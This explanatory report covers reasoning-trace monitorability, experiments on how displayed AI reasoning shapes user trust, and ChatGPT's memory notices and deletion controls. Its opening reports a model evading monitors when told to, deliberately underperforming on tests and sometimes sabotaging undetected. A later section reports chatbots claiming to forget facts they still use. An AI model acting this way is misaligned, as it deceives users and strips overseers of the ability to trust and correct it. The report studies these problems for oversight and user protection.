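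If the statement is accurate, Astra can do at most about twice as many steps as GPT-4 before it has to produce a token. This is a modest gain compared with that from writing a trace. A model that writes a 1,000-token trace goes through its layers about 1,000 times, and each time it can build on what it has already written. Astra therefore still writes traces, and probably still needs them for problems that take many steps.

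Critics worry more about future models. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) quotes Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, who fears that companies will scale up this hidden computation until a model reasons "entirely or almost entirely" without text. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI does not, and urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard.

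According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over what it writes in its trace than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information, which makes it harder to monitor. When OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately do badly on tests without the monitors noticing, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected. OpenAI found no sign that the model hides coded messages in ordinary-looking text.

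Recurrent depth may not be the cause of the decline in monitorability. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* reports that Tomek Korbak, a researcher at OpenAI, attributes it to the models' greater intelligence and not to "architecture changes". Pachocki gives three causes in his essay. Models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, which OpenAI has to supervise. They are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. They can also do more without writing any reasoning. Raschka adds that the decline is mostly associated with shorter, less informative traces, which a more capable model might write whatever its design.

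None of this changes much of what a ChatGPT user sees, because OpenAI was already hiding the trace. But it limits what she could learn from even a perfect summary. If Astra works out most of an answer before it writes anything, an accurate summary of its trace will be short and leave out most of how it reached the answer. She might conclude that the question was easy. It would be worse if the summarizer filled the gap with a plausible argument, because the summary would then contain reasoning that isn't in the trace.

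## How reasoning displays change readers' judgment: four experiments

Users who can read a model's reasoning may judge its answer no better than users who see only the answer, even though they have more evidence. Four experiments published in 2025 and 2026 tested how displayed reasoning affects people's decisions. Two included people who saw only an answer, so they can show what the reasoning adds. In the other two, everyone saw reasoning, and the researchers planted mistakes in it or changed how confident it sounded.

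### Solving problems with and without the reasoning

Fernandes and colleagues predicted that people who saw a reasoning trace or summary would solve more logic problems than people who saw only the chatbot's answer. They also expected summaries to give people the most accurate idea of how well they had done. Each problem appeared beside a chat window. Participants had to ask the chatbot about every problem at least once, and could ask as many further questions as they liked before choosing their own answer.

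| Average | Answer only | Full trace | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, out of 10 | 6.18 | 5.46 | 6.11 |
| Participants' estimate of their score | 7.92 | 7.91 | 8.07 |
| Trust in the AI (1–5) | 3.61 | 3.80 | 3.83 |

The comparison between the summary and the answer alone is more reliable, because both groups used GPT-5. The true effect of the summaries on scores probably lies between a loss of 0.4 problems and a gain of 0.2, given how much scores varied from person to person. The summaries did raise trust, but trust may be easy to raise. Fernandes and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Eiband and others in which even explanations with no real content influenced how much people trusted a system.

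The full-trace group used a different model, GPT-OSS-20B, so the trace may not fully explain why the group solved fewer problems. The researchers chose problems on which the two models did equally well, but one model may still have answered follow-up questions better than the other.

The full-trace group also had to press a button to see the model's final answer. Fernandes and colleagues wanted the button to make people think for themselves first, and they argue that any effect it had should have been to raise scores. But by the time the button appeared, people had already seen the model's long argument about the problem, so their own thinking was no longer independent of it.

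The models solved half the problems, so someone who copied the chatbot's answer every time would have scored five. The full-trace group came closest to that score. In written comments, 35% of that group described the chatbot as their main source of answers, compared with 28% of the summary group. One participant "just followed exactly what it suggested". Another 21% of the full-trace group and 29% of the summary group worked out an answer before comparing it with the model's. About 10% of the full-trace group found the text a burden, and one person asked the chatbot to "dumb it down". The researchers analyzed comments only from people who saw reasoning, so it is unclear whether the answer-only group copied less.

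None of the displays helped people tell which of their answers were wrong. After each problem, participants rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They were more confident in their correct answers than in their incorrect ones by 6.5 points with the answer alone, 4.7 with the trace and 6.2 with the summary, and these gaps did not differ reliably. Participants who reported planning and checking their thinking more carefully when working with AI overestimated their scores slightly more.

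A total score can't show why the full-trace group did worse. These participants may have accepted more of the AI's wrong answers or rejected more of its right ones. To tell which happened, a study has to record separately how people respond to right and wrong answers.

### False trust

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, did this by asking people only whether the AI's answer was correct. The participants were high-school graduates, and the problems came from the math, physics and chemistry sections of a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. The researchers wanted people who knew enough to follow an explanation but not enough to solve the problem themselves.

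Each participant judged eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, of which four were wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment. There were five groups of 25 people. Besides R1's answer, they saw:

- nothing else;
- R1's full reasoning trace;
- a summary of the trace, written by GPT-4o-mini;
- an argument for the answer, which another model, DeepSeek V3, wrote afterwards;
- arguments for and against the answer, also by DeepSeek V3.

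The researchers define false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong:

false trust = wrong answers accepted ÷ all answers accepted

A low false trust figure can come from good judgment or from general suspicion. If someone accepts six of the eight answers and two of those six are wrong, her false trust is 33%. If she accepts all eight, it is 50%, and it will also average about 50% if she decides by flipping a coin. But if she accepts one right answer and rejects the other seven, it is zero, even though she has rejected three right answers.

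The table separates right answers from wrong ones to make the results easier to understand. It converts the paper's percentages into how many of 50 right answers and how many of 50 wrong answers each group would accept.

| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted, of 50 | Wrong answers accepted, of 50 | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 30 | 27 | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 38 | 27 | 41.9% |
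| Summary of the trace | 33 | 26 | 43.6% |
| Argument for the answer | 37 | 29 | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 34 | 23 | 40.9% |

For the trace, another of the paper's tables implies 28 wrong answers instead of 27.

Palod and colleagues found that people who saw the trace accepted seven or eight more right answers than people who saw only the answer, and at most one more wrong one. This doesn't support their conclusion that traces are "persuasive but not informative", meaning that they make people accept more answers whether or not the answers are right. If that were so, acceptance of right and wrong answers should have risen by a similar amount. Their same conclusion about one-sided arguments fits the argument for the answer slightly better, but that argument also increased acceptance of right answers more than wrong ones.

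The paper's introduction also states that traces and explanations "significantly increased false trust", yet false trust was highest among people who saw only the answer. In a footnote, the researchers suggest that these people knew too little to tell whether an answer shown alone was correct. If so, the other displays must have given people some information that helped them judge the answer.

The paper uses the word "significantly" but reports no significance tests. Each group judged about 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones. If every judgment were independent, the difference between two groups would have a margin of error of roughly seven answers in 50. The trace's effect on right answers is at the edge of this margin, and every difference between groups on wrong answers is inside it. The real margins are probably wider, because each person made eight judgments and some people accept more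 answers than others. So the experiment is too small to show whether traces mislead people or help them.

The effect may depend on how much the reader already knows. Before seeing each answer, participants said whether they could solve the problem. When they said they couldn't, they judged 47% of answers correctly with the answer alone and 59% with the trace. When they said they knew the solution immediately, they judged 80% correctly with the answer alone and 64% with the trace. A trace might help someone who can't solve the problem and distract someone who already knows the right answer. But few participants said they knew a solution immediately, and this difference could be due to chance.

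### Arguments for and against an answer

DeepSeek V3 wrote arguments for and against R1's answer to a problem, using up to 250 words for each side. It was given the problem and the answer but not told whether the answer was right. When displayed to readers, such arguments are not presented as an account of how R1 reached its answer.

In one problem, R1 had correctly evaluated an integral. The case against its answer listed mistakes someone could make, such as forgetting to divide by two or getting a sign wrong, but R1 had made none of them. A reader who took these warnings about this type of problem as evidence about R1's work would have been misled.

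People who saw both sides accepted the fewest wrong answers, and Palod and colleagues describe this display as the only one that genuinely improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. However, people who saw the trace also judged 60.4% of answers correctly, the same as those who saw both sides, compared with 53.8% for people who saw only the answer. The trace group accepted about four more right answers in 50 than the group that saw both sides, and also about four more wrong ones.

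Which display is better therefore depends on whether it is worse to accept a wrong answer or to reject a right one. Someone checking a medicine dose would do well to reject a few right answers if that means accepting fewer wrong ones, while someone who wants a recipe for leftover rice may prefer the opposite.

People who saw the objections accepted about four more right answers than people who saw only the answer. If the objections had simply made people more suspicious of everything, those who saw them should have accepted fewer. This difference is also within the margin of error, so settling the question would take a larger experiment.

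Companies that keep their models' reasoning private can use this kind of display, because they can generate the arguments without revealing the trace. The disadvantages are the cost of running another model and up to 500 words of extra reading for each answer. If the objections appear under every answer and are usually irrelevant, people may also learn to ignore them.

### Which flaws people notice

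Reasoning can help readers catch a wrong answer only if they notice when the reasoning is bad. Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Reasoning*, tested this with easy factual questions. They gave 68 people six questions each, along with an AI's answers and reasoning, and planted a mistake in the reasoning for three of the six. In the published example, the AI correctly answers that Miami is not on the American West Coast, but the flawed version of its reasoning first places Miami in California, then on the Atlantic.

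Participants accepted 94% of answers when the reasoning was sound and 86% when it was flawed. Their trust in the information fell from 4.09 to 3.81 on a five-point scale. One participant wrote that the answer "seemed more right, while reasoning said something else", which made them more wary.

People who reject a right answer because its reasoning contains a blunder, as in the Miami example, end up worse off, even though their wariness is reasonable. The experiment therefore shows that people react to flawed reasoning, but not that reading it improves their decisions. It also can't support Sun and colleagues' claim that flawed reasoning reduced trust more than showing no reasoning would have, because reasoning was available to every group.

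*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) used harder material and 800 participants. Each person saw a picture, a short description of a social situation, and a model's reasoning about whether someone's behavior was morally acceptable. The researchers started with sound reasoning from OpenAI's GPT-4V. For some participants, they removed a necessary step, made the text contradict itself, or added a detail that wasn't in the picture or the description.

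Participants then said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, how much they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgments. Half the verdicts matched the moral labels in the dataset that the situations came from.

| Reasoning | Reported an error | When the verdict matched the label | When it did not | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
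| Sound | 15.5% | 4% | 27% | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 31% | 48% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 55% | 82% | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 51% | 78% | 2.22 |

About 60% of people did not notice the missing step. The true figure may be higher, because 15.5% reported an error even when the reasoning was sound, so some who reported one in the shortened version were probably guessing.

This is a particular problem for reasoning summaries, which have to leave things out. The invented summary about the boiler was misleading mainly because of what it left out. If people often miss a gap in an argument even when a researcher asks them to look for errors, they seem unlikely to notice one while skimming a summary in a chat app.

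Missing steps were also the most common flaw when Park and colleagues examined unaltered explanations from six models. They affected 56% to 68% of the explanations, depending on the model. Some of these gaps are probably harmless, since people also leave out obvious steps. The researchers acknowledge that participants may have seen some of the planted omissions the same way.

When Park and colleagues asked AI models to find the errors, the models also had the most trouble with missing steps. In one test, a model caught 31% of missing steps when asked only whether there was an error, and 90% when told to look for missing premises. But with the second instruction, it also reported errors in half of the sound explanations, up from a fifth. Telling users of a chat product to watch for missing steps might likewise lead them to catch more missing steps but also to see errors in more sound explanations,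 though nobody has tested this.

The verdict affected how people read the reasoning. When the reasoning was sound, 27% reported an error if the verdict contradicted the dataset's label, but only 4% did if it matched. Most participants probably shared the moral view in the label, so they seem to have judged the reasoning partly by whether they agreed with its conclusion. This is partly rational, since a wrong conclusion suggests a mistake somewhere. But it makes reasoning a weak safeguard when the user and the model share a mistaken view, because the user will have little reason to look closely.

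People lowered their trust when they noticed a flaw in the model's reasoning, but many didn't notice it. Among people who saw flawed reasoning, those who reported an error gave an average trust rating of 1.99, while those who didn't gave 3.12, close to the 3.23 for sound reasoning. So Park and colleagues go too far when they claim that people often base their trust on agreement with the verdict "regardless of flaws in the model's reasoning".

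### Confident wording and the timing of the display

Both experiments also varied how certain the reasoning sounded. Sun and colleagues added a sentence at the end, such as "I feel very certain about how I think about this question", or a hesitant equivalent. Participants accepted 96% of answers after a confident sentence, 91% with no added sentence and 84% after a hesitant one. The researchers added these sentences regardless of whether the reasoning was sound. Acceptance differed by 12 percentage points between confident and hesitant wording, but by only eight between sound and flawed reasoning.

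Park and colleagues changed words throughout the reasoning, using "definitely" and "clear" in the confident version and "might" and "perhaps" in the hedged one. Of the people who saw the hedged version, 50.4% reported an error, compared with 47.0% for the original wording and 40.5% for the confident version. Trust and agreement barely changed. The researchers conclude that a confident tone makes people less critical.

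That conclusion is plausible, but the averages appear to include people who read sound reasoning. Across the three kinds of flawed reasoning, about 58% of people reported an error, more than for any of the tones. Part of the drop could therefore be a fall in false alarms, which would be an improvement. But Park and colleagues report that the effect was strongest for missing steps, so the confident wording probably caused some people to miss real flaws.

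Confident wording raised trust in Sun and colleagues' experiment but not in Park and colleagues'. One possible reason is that Sun and colleagues' participants could each compare confident, hesitant and neutral versions, while Park and colleagues' participants saw only one. An explicit statement of certainty is also harder to overlook than a few changed adverbs. People may also rely less on the model's tone for moral questions, where they already have opinions, than for facts they are unsure about.

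Sun and colleagues found that the timing of the reasoning made no reliable difference to how often people accepted answers. Participants accepted 89% of answers when the reasoning appeared at the same time as the answer, 95% when it appeared after a short delay, and 88% when they had to press a button to see it. With only about 23 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. The button version is the closest to many chat apps, which hide the reasoning until the user opens it. Fernandes and colleagues left this version out because it would have complicated their design. In everyday use, reasoning displays may usually have no effect because users never open them.

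### Easier reasoning, same decisions

Better formatting might make long traces easier to use. Schröppel (2026), in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, broke a model's solutions to school math problems into separate steps. Each step listed its goal, assumptions and result, and users could click to highlight the earlier steps it depended on. In an experiment with 80 people, one group checked four solutions in this format and the other checked four in ordinary step-by-step text. Two of the four solutions were wrong.

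People rated the new format as more useful (5.83 against 5.43 out of 7) and easier to use (6.09 against 5.69), but they judged 62% of the solutions correctly, compared with 68% for people who read ordinary text. This difference was not statistically significant, so the format may have had no effect on accuracy or a small one in either direction. Schröppel suggests that the structured solutions' length may have cancelled out their benefits, because they were about three times as long. Fernandes and colleagues also found that people liked their summaries more but didn't make better decisions with them.

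*RETRACE* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) turned reasoning traces into interactive diagrams. One version arranged the phases of the reasoning as nested boxes and another placed them on a timeline, with the original text available by clicking. In a study of 18 people, both versions helped participants understand the model's reasoning more accurately and with less effort than the raw text did.

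This format has the clearest benefit of any discussed here. It helps readers understand the text of the trace, but Felder and colleagues point out that their tool does not address whether the trace accurately describes the model's computation. If R1's trace leaves out the hint that determined the model's answer, a diagram of the trace will leave it out too, and will make the remaining argument easier to follow.

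### Why the experiments disagree about full traces

The results conflict mainly on the full trace, which was associated with lower scores in Fernandes and colleagues' experiment but somewhat better judgments in Palod and colleagues'. The table lists design differences that could affect the results.

| Experiment | What people did | Anyone without reasoning? | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
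| Fernandes and colleagues | Solved logic problems with a chatbot | Yes | Half the problems |
| Palod and colleagues | Judged answers to hard exam problems | Yes | Half the answers |
| Sun and colleagues | Accepted or rejected answers to factual questions | No | Not in the published example |
| Park and colleagues | Looked for errors in moral reasoning | No | Half the verdicts, by the dataset's label |

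The difference in models may explain part of the conflict. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, R1 produced the answers for every group, so only the display changed. Fernandes and colleagues changed both the model and the display, so the change of model alone could have lowered the full-trace group's scores.

The tasks also differ in how much people could do alone. Many adults can solve a logic problem with some patience, so a long trace may replace thinking that would have gone well. It replaces little when the problem comes from an elite engineering exam, since few high-school graduates could solve it. Palod and colleagues' results fit this explanation, because the trace seemed to help people who couldn't solve a problem and to hurt those who knew the solution.

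Finally, the conflict could be due to chance, because Palod and colleagues had only 25 people in each group, while Fernandes and colleagues had more than 180. One experiment has a confounded comparison and the other has too few participants, so it is still unclear whether full traces help or harm.

### What readers think the text is

None of the four experiments directly asked participants whether they thought the text was a record of the model's work, another model's summary of that work, or an argument written after the answer. This matters because a reader can accept a wrong answer for different reasons. She may believe she watched the model work it out, in which case the display has misled her about the system. Or she may find the argument convincing wherever it came from.

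Palod and colleagues came closest to asking this when, after each problem, they asked people whether "the AI reasoning" had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. The share who said yes was 83% for the argument in favor, 72% for the arguments on both sides, 64% for the summary and 57% for R1's trace. A different model had written the highest-rated text afterwards. The trace, which was rated lowest, was the only text R1 had produced on the way to its answer.

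Taken literally, this means that most people thought the later argument explained how R1 had reached its answer. But some may have meant only that it helped them understand the solution, since a short, tidy argument does that better than a long trace. The question's wording may also have misled them. The screen introduced the argument with "This answer may be correct because", which doesn't describe the model's process, but the question then called it "the AI reasoning". The trace and the summary also had the same heading on the screen, "AI reasoning", so people couldn't tell from the heading which one they were reading.

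People accepted 87% of the answers when they said the trace had helped, and 36% when they said it hadn't. The feeling of understanding may have led them to accept the answer, or people who already doubted an answer may have been less willing to call its explanation helpful.

Some of Sun and colleagues' participants seem to have treated the displayed reasoning as a view of the model at work. One wrote that it showed whether the answer was "hiding any context". The researchers had prepared the reasoning in advance and planted mistakes in half of it. But they had asked how seeing the AI's "thinking process" affected people's trust, so participants may have picked up this language from the question.

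Readers also can't be expected to recognize an unfaithful explanation. Palod and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Sharma and others in which people found answers with unfaithful explanations as trustworthy as answers with faithful ones, as long as they saw them separately. Someone reading a single chat reply likewise has no other explanation to compare it with.

An experiment could test the effect of this belief by showing everyone the same answer and text and changing only the heading. Some people would see "AI reasoning", some "Summary by a second AI" and some "Argument written after the answer". Each heading would have to be believable for that text. The researchers would ask people whether the answer is correct, and then what they thought the text was.

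If people accept fewer wrong answers when the heading says that the text came later, their belief about its origin was affecting their decisions, and a misleading heading does harm. If they accept as many, the argument itself is persuading them, and an accurate heading would correct their understanding of the system but not protect them from wrong answers. With four wrong answers per person, the experiment would need at least 100 people for each heading to reliably detect a difference of five wrong answers in 50, four times as many people as Palod and colleagues had in each group.

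## Memory notices: ChatGPT

An answer in ChatGPT can depend on something the user typed months earlier in a different conversation. OpenAI calls this feature memory. Over the years, OpenAI has signaled it to users in several ways, including a "Memory updated" notice, a settings page and a list of "Sources" below some answers.

### How ChatGPT remembers

ChatGPT's memory is text that OpenAI stores outside the model and adds to later prompts, because the model doesn't learn from its users. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) contrasts this with training, which embeds information in the model's weights. Removing one fact from a trained model is much harder than deleting a stored note.

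Chats can also be used for training, which has a separate setting from memory. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* says the company may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models if "Improve the model for everyone" is on. A user who wants neither memory nor training has to review both settings.

OpenAI began testing memory in February 2024 with a list of short notes called saved memories. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied chat records that users had requested from OpenAI and donated, and worked out from them how ChatGPT saves these notes. The model sends the text of the note in a call to a tool named "bio", which returns "model set context updated".

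In April 2025 OpenAI added a second source, the user's past conversations. OpenAI's *Dreaming* explains that a background process reviews the chat history and determines what to carry forward, without the user asking it to remember anything. OpenAI announced the change on social media and in a note at the top of its original launch post, *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024). Free users got a lighter version that June, which turned on automatically for anyone who had memory enabled. The Decoder (2025) reported that ChatGPT asked users first in the European Economic Area and a few neighboring countries.

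On 4 June 2026, OpenAI began rolling out a new version that relies mainly on the background process, according to Thurrott. OpenAI said it made the change because saved notes went out of date and users had to correct them by hand. The new system can change "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over. Users see a memory summary instead of a list of notes, although some can switch back to the list.

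### One fact, from message to deletion

Suppose a librarian asks ChatGPT, "I'm thinking of leaving my job. Can you improve my résumé?" The table shows what happens to the fact that the librarian is thinking of leaving, in an account that uses both the list of saved memories and past chats.

| Step | What she sees | What she doesn't see |
|---|---|---|
| She sends the message | A better résumé | The model writes a note: "User is planning to leave her job at the library." |
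| ChatGPT saves the note | "Memory updated" | The note is now separate from the chat |
| Months later, she asks for help with her annual self-assessment | A draft that stresses skills useful to other employers, perhaps with a list of sources | The product put the note into the prompt |
| She deletes the note | The note disappears from the list | The résumé chat still contains the fact, and OpenAI may keep a log of the deleted note for up to 30 days |
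| She asks for more career advice | An answer that may again assume she is leaving | ChatGPT can find the fact in the résumé chat |

The note changed "thinking of leaving" to "planning to leave", and she would find out only if she opened and read the notice. The note also influenced a draft that her manager will read. If she doesn't spot the slant, she has no reason to look for its cause.

### What the notices cover

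OpenAI added the "Memory updated" notice in September 2024, after feedback from its first test. Users could hover over it to open the full list of notes and delete any they didn't want. The notice appears when ChatGPT saves a note, not when it uses one, so in the example it would appear beside the résumé but not the self-assessment.

It is also a poor fit for the background process, which draws on many conversations and so has no single reply to attach a notice to. OpenAI's launch posts don't describe an equivalent notice for this process, and its current guide to memory doesn't mention "Memory updated".

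The list of sources shows material that ChatGPT used in an answer. According to Dataconomy, it arrived with the model GPT-5.5 Instant and can include a past chat, a saved memory, a file or an email. But OpenAI warns that the list "may not show every factor that shaped a response", so ChatGPT may have used memory even when an answer has no sources. ChatGPT also leaves the list out when a user shares a conversation by link, so the recipient may mistake advice tailored to the sender for general advice.

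The memory summary is incomplete too. OpenAI says the summary may omit details that are less relevant or unsuitable for a summary. If the librarian finds nothing in it about leaving her job, she can't conclude that ChatGPT has no record of her leaving. Until April 2025 she could have checked, because the list of saved memories held everything ChatGPT carried over between chats, apart from instructions she had written herself. The new memory is probably more accurate than the old list, but users can no longer inspect all of it.

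Anthropic and Google face the same problem. *What should AI forget?* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude's memory changed in August 2026. The memory now covers both ordinary chats and Cowork, a product for longer tasks. Users see its contents as topics they can edit, and it protects sensitive topics by default. Google's Gemini can draw on emails, photos and calendar entries as well as chats. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all offer a temporary or "incognito" chat that doesn't add to memory, but the user has to choose it before typing anything.

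### What remains after deletion

A fact may exist in several places, and each of ChatGPT's controls removes it from only some of them.

| What the user does | What can remain |
|---|---|
| Deletes a saved memory | Mentions of the fact in past chats, and a log for up to 30 days |
| Deletes the chat where she mentioned it | A saved memory created from that chat |
| Selects "Don't mention this again" | The original chat, file or email |
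| Selects "Delete and turn off memory" | Past chats |
| Turns off the use of past chats | The chats and any saved memories |
| Disconnects an app, such as Gmail | Past chats that used its content |

OpenAI tells users who want to remove a saved fact completely to delete the memory, the chat where they first shared it and any other source that contains it. If a user turns memory off and later turns it on again, ChatGPT may create new memories from the old chats.

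"Don't mention this again" is the control most likely to mislead. OpenAI explains that it reduces future references to the information. The label refers only to mentioning the fact, but someone who selects it may believe that ChatGPT will stop using the fact. If the fact kept influencing answers without being mentioned, the user would lose her best clue that ChatGPT still had it.

Removing a remembered fact from Gemini can be similarly complicated. Xu and colleagues note that if the fact came from a connected app, users may have to both delete the relevant chats and disconnect the app, because either can keep supplying it.

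### "I've forgotten that"

In its launch post, OpenAI told users, "If you want ChatGPT to forget something, just tell it." Ohrimenko gave ChatGPT a fact and asked it to forget it, but the fact reappeared in the next exchange. When Ohrimenko tried this with Microsoft's Copilot, the fact disappeared from the list of saved memories, and Copilot replied that it would not retain the fact. Copilot then referred to the fact again because it was still in the chat history.

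These are single examples, so they show that the error occurs but not how often. It can occur because the model generates replies such as "I've forgotten that", while other software has to do the deleting. The model can write the reply whether or not that software has run. Even if the software deletes a note, the same fact may remain in the conversation that the model receives with the next message.

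Gemini lets users delete single prompts, but Ohrimenko found that this can fail as well, because later replies may contain the information indirectly. If a user tells a chatbot that she lives in Paris and then asks about nearby museums, the answer will reveal where she lives even after she deletes her first message. Ohrimenko therefore proposes a stricter definition of what has to go:

traces of a message = the message + every reply whose prompt contained it + the traces of those replies

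In the librarian's case, the traces would include the draft of her self-assessment. Ohrimenko concedes that this standard may seem strict, since many of those replies will reveal nothing. In a chatbot that puts the whole conversation into every prompt, deleting one early message would mean deleting every reply after it. Ohrimenko's system avoids this by putting only the most relevant earlier messages into each prompt and recording which ones it used.

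The opposite error would be a reply saying that ChatGPT will remember something that the product never saves. There seem to be no published tests of this error, although it could do more harm. Someone who tells a chatbot about a nut allergy and reads that it will remember may not mention the allergy the next time she asks for a recipe.

Researchers could look for this error in the older list of saved memories by collecting donated chat records in which ChatGPT promises to remember something and checking whether "model set context updated" appears beside the promise. This would work less well for the newer system, which selects what to keep in the background, so a promise made during the conversation is partly a prediction of what the system will keep.

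### What people think chatbots remember

Some people expect a chatbot to remember more than it does. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) describes logs in which users referred to earlier sessions that the model could not see. One user had forgotten an instruction from an earlier session and asked the model to repeat it, and the model replied that it kept nothing between interactions. Another user insisted, "no, i gave you the script already".

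Others expect it to remember less. *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* reports interviews with 18 people in China, including some who thought that memory ends with the conversation. Either group of users could be right about one product and wrong about another, and which group is right about ChatGPT can depend on whether memory is on. People can't work this out from general knowledge of language models, so they depend on information in the product.

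Interviewees also commonly thought that the chatbot remembers by training on users' conversations. One participant wondered whether the company relabeled old chats and put them back into the model. Memory doesn't work this way, though OpenAI may separately use the same chats for training. The belief makes memory seem permanent, so a person who holds it may think that deleting a note is pointless. It also suggests that other users might see the information.

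Some participants came closer. One described memory as the model's "own summary of the input", which fits the memory summary OpenAI introduced later. Others said they didn't know, including one who was unsure whether ChatGPT had a memory at all. An AI researcher in the group had never used the feature.

Eighteen interviews are too few to show how common each belief is. Only 28% knew how a chatbot produces its answers, but there is no comparable figure for memory because no large survey seems to have asked people how it works.

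In *AI Never Forgets*, Chen, Molina and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 users about what ChatGPT had stored on them. Most were unpleasantly surprised to learn what it remembered. They also tended to see its memory as detailed, accurate and unable to forget. Studies of stored memories give users more reason to be surprised than to believe the memory is accurate.

### What ChatGPT had saved

Dash and colleagues analyzed 2,050 saved memories from the records of 80 users in the United States and Europe. They searched the users' messages for phrases such as "remember" and "add to memory" and found requests for only 84 of the memories, or 4%. ChatGPT had saved the rest without being asked. The search would miss requests phrased differently, and perhaps those in other languages, so the true share of requested memories may be higher.

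A larger analysis makes a big undercount unlikely. Garimella, in *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, used a language model to label 12,112 memories from 766 users and found signs of a request in only 0.6% of them. However, another OpenAI help page, *How does "Reference saved memories" work?*, describes saved memories as details "you have explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember". By these counts, that description is wrong for at least nine memories in ten. *Memory in ChatGPT* more accurately says that ChatGPT can also save details it considers useful.

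Columbia Journalism Review points out that "You're in control" appears five times in OpenAI's memory documentation. Users have controls, but they mostly use them after ChatGPT has selected what to save.

About 65% of the notes in Garimella's sample recorded nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a way of working. But one contained a student's database username and password, and others listed psychiatric drugs with their doses. More than a quarter of the users had notes with identifying information about other people, such as their children's names and ages or a spouse's employer.

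OpenAI said in 2024 that it was steering ChatGPT away from remembering sensitive information, such as health details, unless users asked it to. Dash and colleagues found that 7% of memories contained data in the categories that European law protects most strictly, usually about health. They found that 28% contained personal data of any kind, including names, and Columbia Journalism Review mistakenly gives this as the figure for the strictly protected categories.

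Dash and colleagues also checked whether the notes matched what users had written. They gave GPT-4o each note with the user's earlier messages and memories, and asked how well these supported the note.

| Support for the note | Share of notes |
|---|---|
| Stated directly or paraphrased | 77% |
| Logically inferred | 14% |
| Weakly supported | 5% |
| Unsupported or contradicted | 4% |

The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, 84% of memories "directly grounded in user context", but this is based on how many of a memory's words appear in the user's history. Some of the 4% may also be correct, because a few memories came from uploaded files that GPT-4o did not see.

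In the weakly supported notes, ChatGPT can treat a request as evidence of a trait. One user wrote, "Give me bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana." That is a reasonable guess, but the user might have been choosing music for someone else. If the notice read "Saved: User likes Nirvana", the user could quickly correct a mistake. It instead reads "Memory updated", so the user has to open another page to find out what ChatGPT saved.

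### The case for quiet memory

A company could reasonably keep memory in the background. People don't want a colleague to announce every fact he recalls, and if most notes are as trivial as "User prefers concise answers", users would soon ignore notices about them. On this view, anyone who cares can look in the settings.

Some users prefer memory to work without comment. In *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), people who use AI companions distinguished between using a memory and announcing it. They could feel that a companion knew them from how it behaved, without it saying that it remembered. One participant valued explicit references to the past, but only when the purpose was to revisit it and the details were right.

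This is a good argument against a chatbot that keeps saying "As you told me in March", but a weaker one against a small label outside the reply, which a user can ignore.

Notices about saving would not interrupt people often. In the conversations where Dash and colleagues found memories, ChatGPT saved something in 2,050 of 22,971 exchanges, or about one in eleven. The rate across all conversations must be lower, because many had no saved memories.

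The argument that people can look in the settings is weaker. Xu and colleagues gave 15 people a test version of a chatbot with ordinary memory controls. After each person sent a message about a private matter, the researchers asked them to imagine they didn't want the chatbot to keep it. Only three found the page for managing memories. Seven asked the chatbot to forget, which failed in Ohrimenko's examples, and two deleted the conversation.

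The participants were using an unfamiliar app on a researcher's shared screen, which may have made the page harder to find. But all of them had previously wanted an AI to forget something, so they were probably more interested in these controls than most users. One participant who found the page deleted both the notes and the conversation to "cover my bases", but still wasn't sure whether the chatbot could use the information in them.

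Participants also tried a version that kept chosen kinds of information out of memory and showed a banner when it did so. Twelve of the 15 found its memory easier to understand. The median rating for understanding rose from 3.5 to 4.5 out of 5, and the median for trust rose from 3 to 4. We can't attribute these increases to the banner alone, because the new version also blocked information automatically. The new version did not clearly reduce the mental effort of managing memory.

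Xu and colleagues cite more direct evidence from a 2025 pilot study by Yan, Fischer and Clos. People rated a chatbot with memory worse when they couldn't see what it remembered and better when they could. If this holds in larger studies, companies have a commercial reason to make memory visible.

Using a memory without saying so can also change an answer in ways the reader can't detect. In the tests in *Remembered as Brief* (2026), a user mentions in passing being anxious about numbers or forms while asking about something unrelated, such as a dinner menu. The model writes its own notes for later, then answers a question in which some information is critical to a decision. Depending on the model, 78% to 100% of the notes recorded the remark as if it were a lasting trait.

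The effect on the answers was smaller. The share of answers that left out critical information was eight percentage points higher for DeepSeek's model and four points higher for Claude Haiku than with notes from the same chat without the remark. The increases of three or four points for the other three models could be due to chance. Gemini left out critical information more often even with notes from the chat without the remark, in 27% of answers compared with 16% in the baseline.

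Someone who reads such an answer sees only a clear, friendly reply with fewer numbers. She doesn't know that information was left out, and a settings page won't help if she has no reason to open it. If the reply included a line such as "Shortened because you find numbers stressful", she could ask for the figures.

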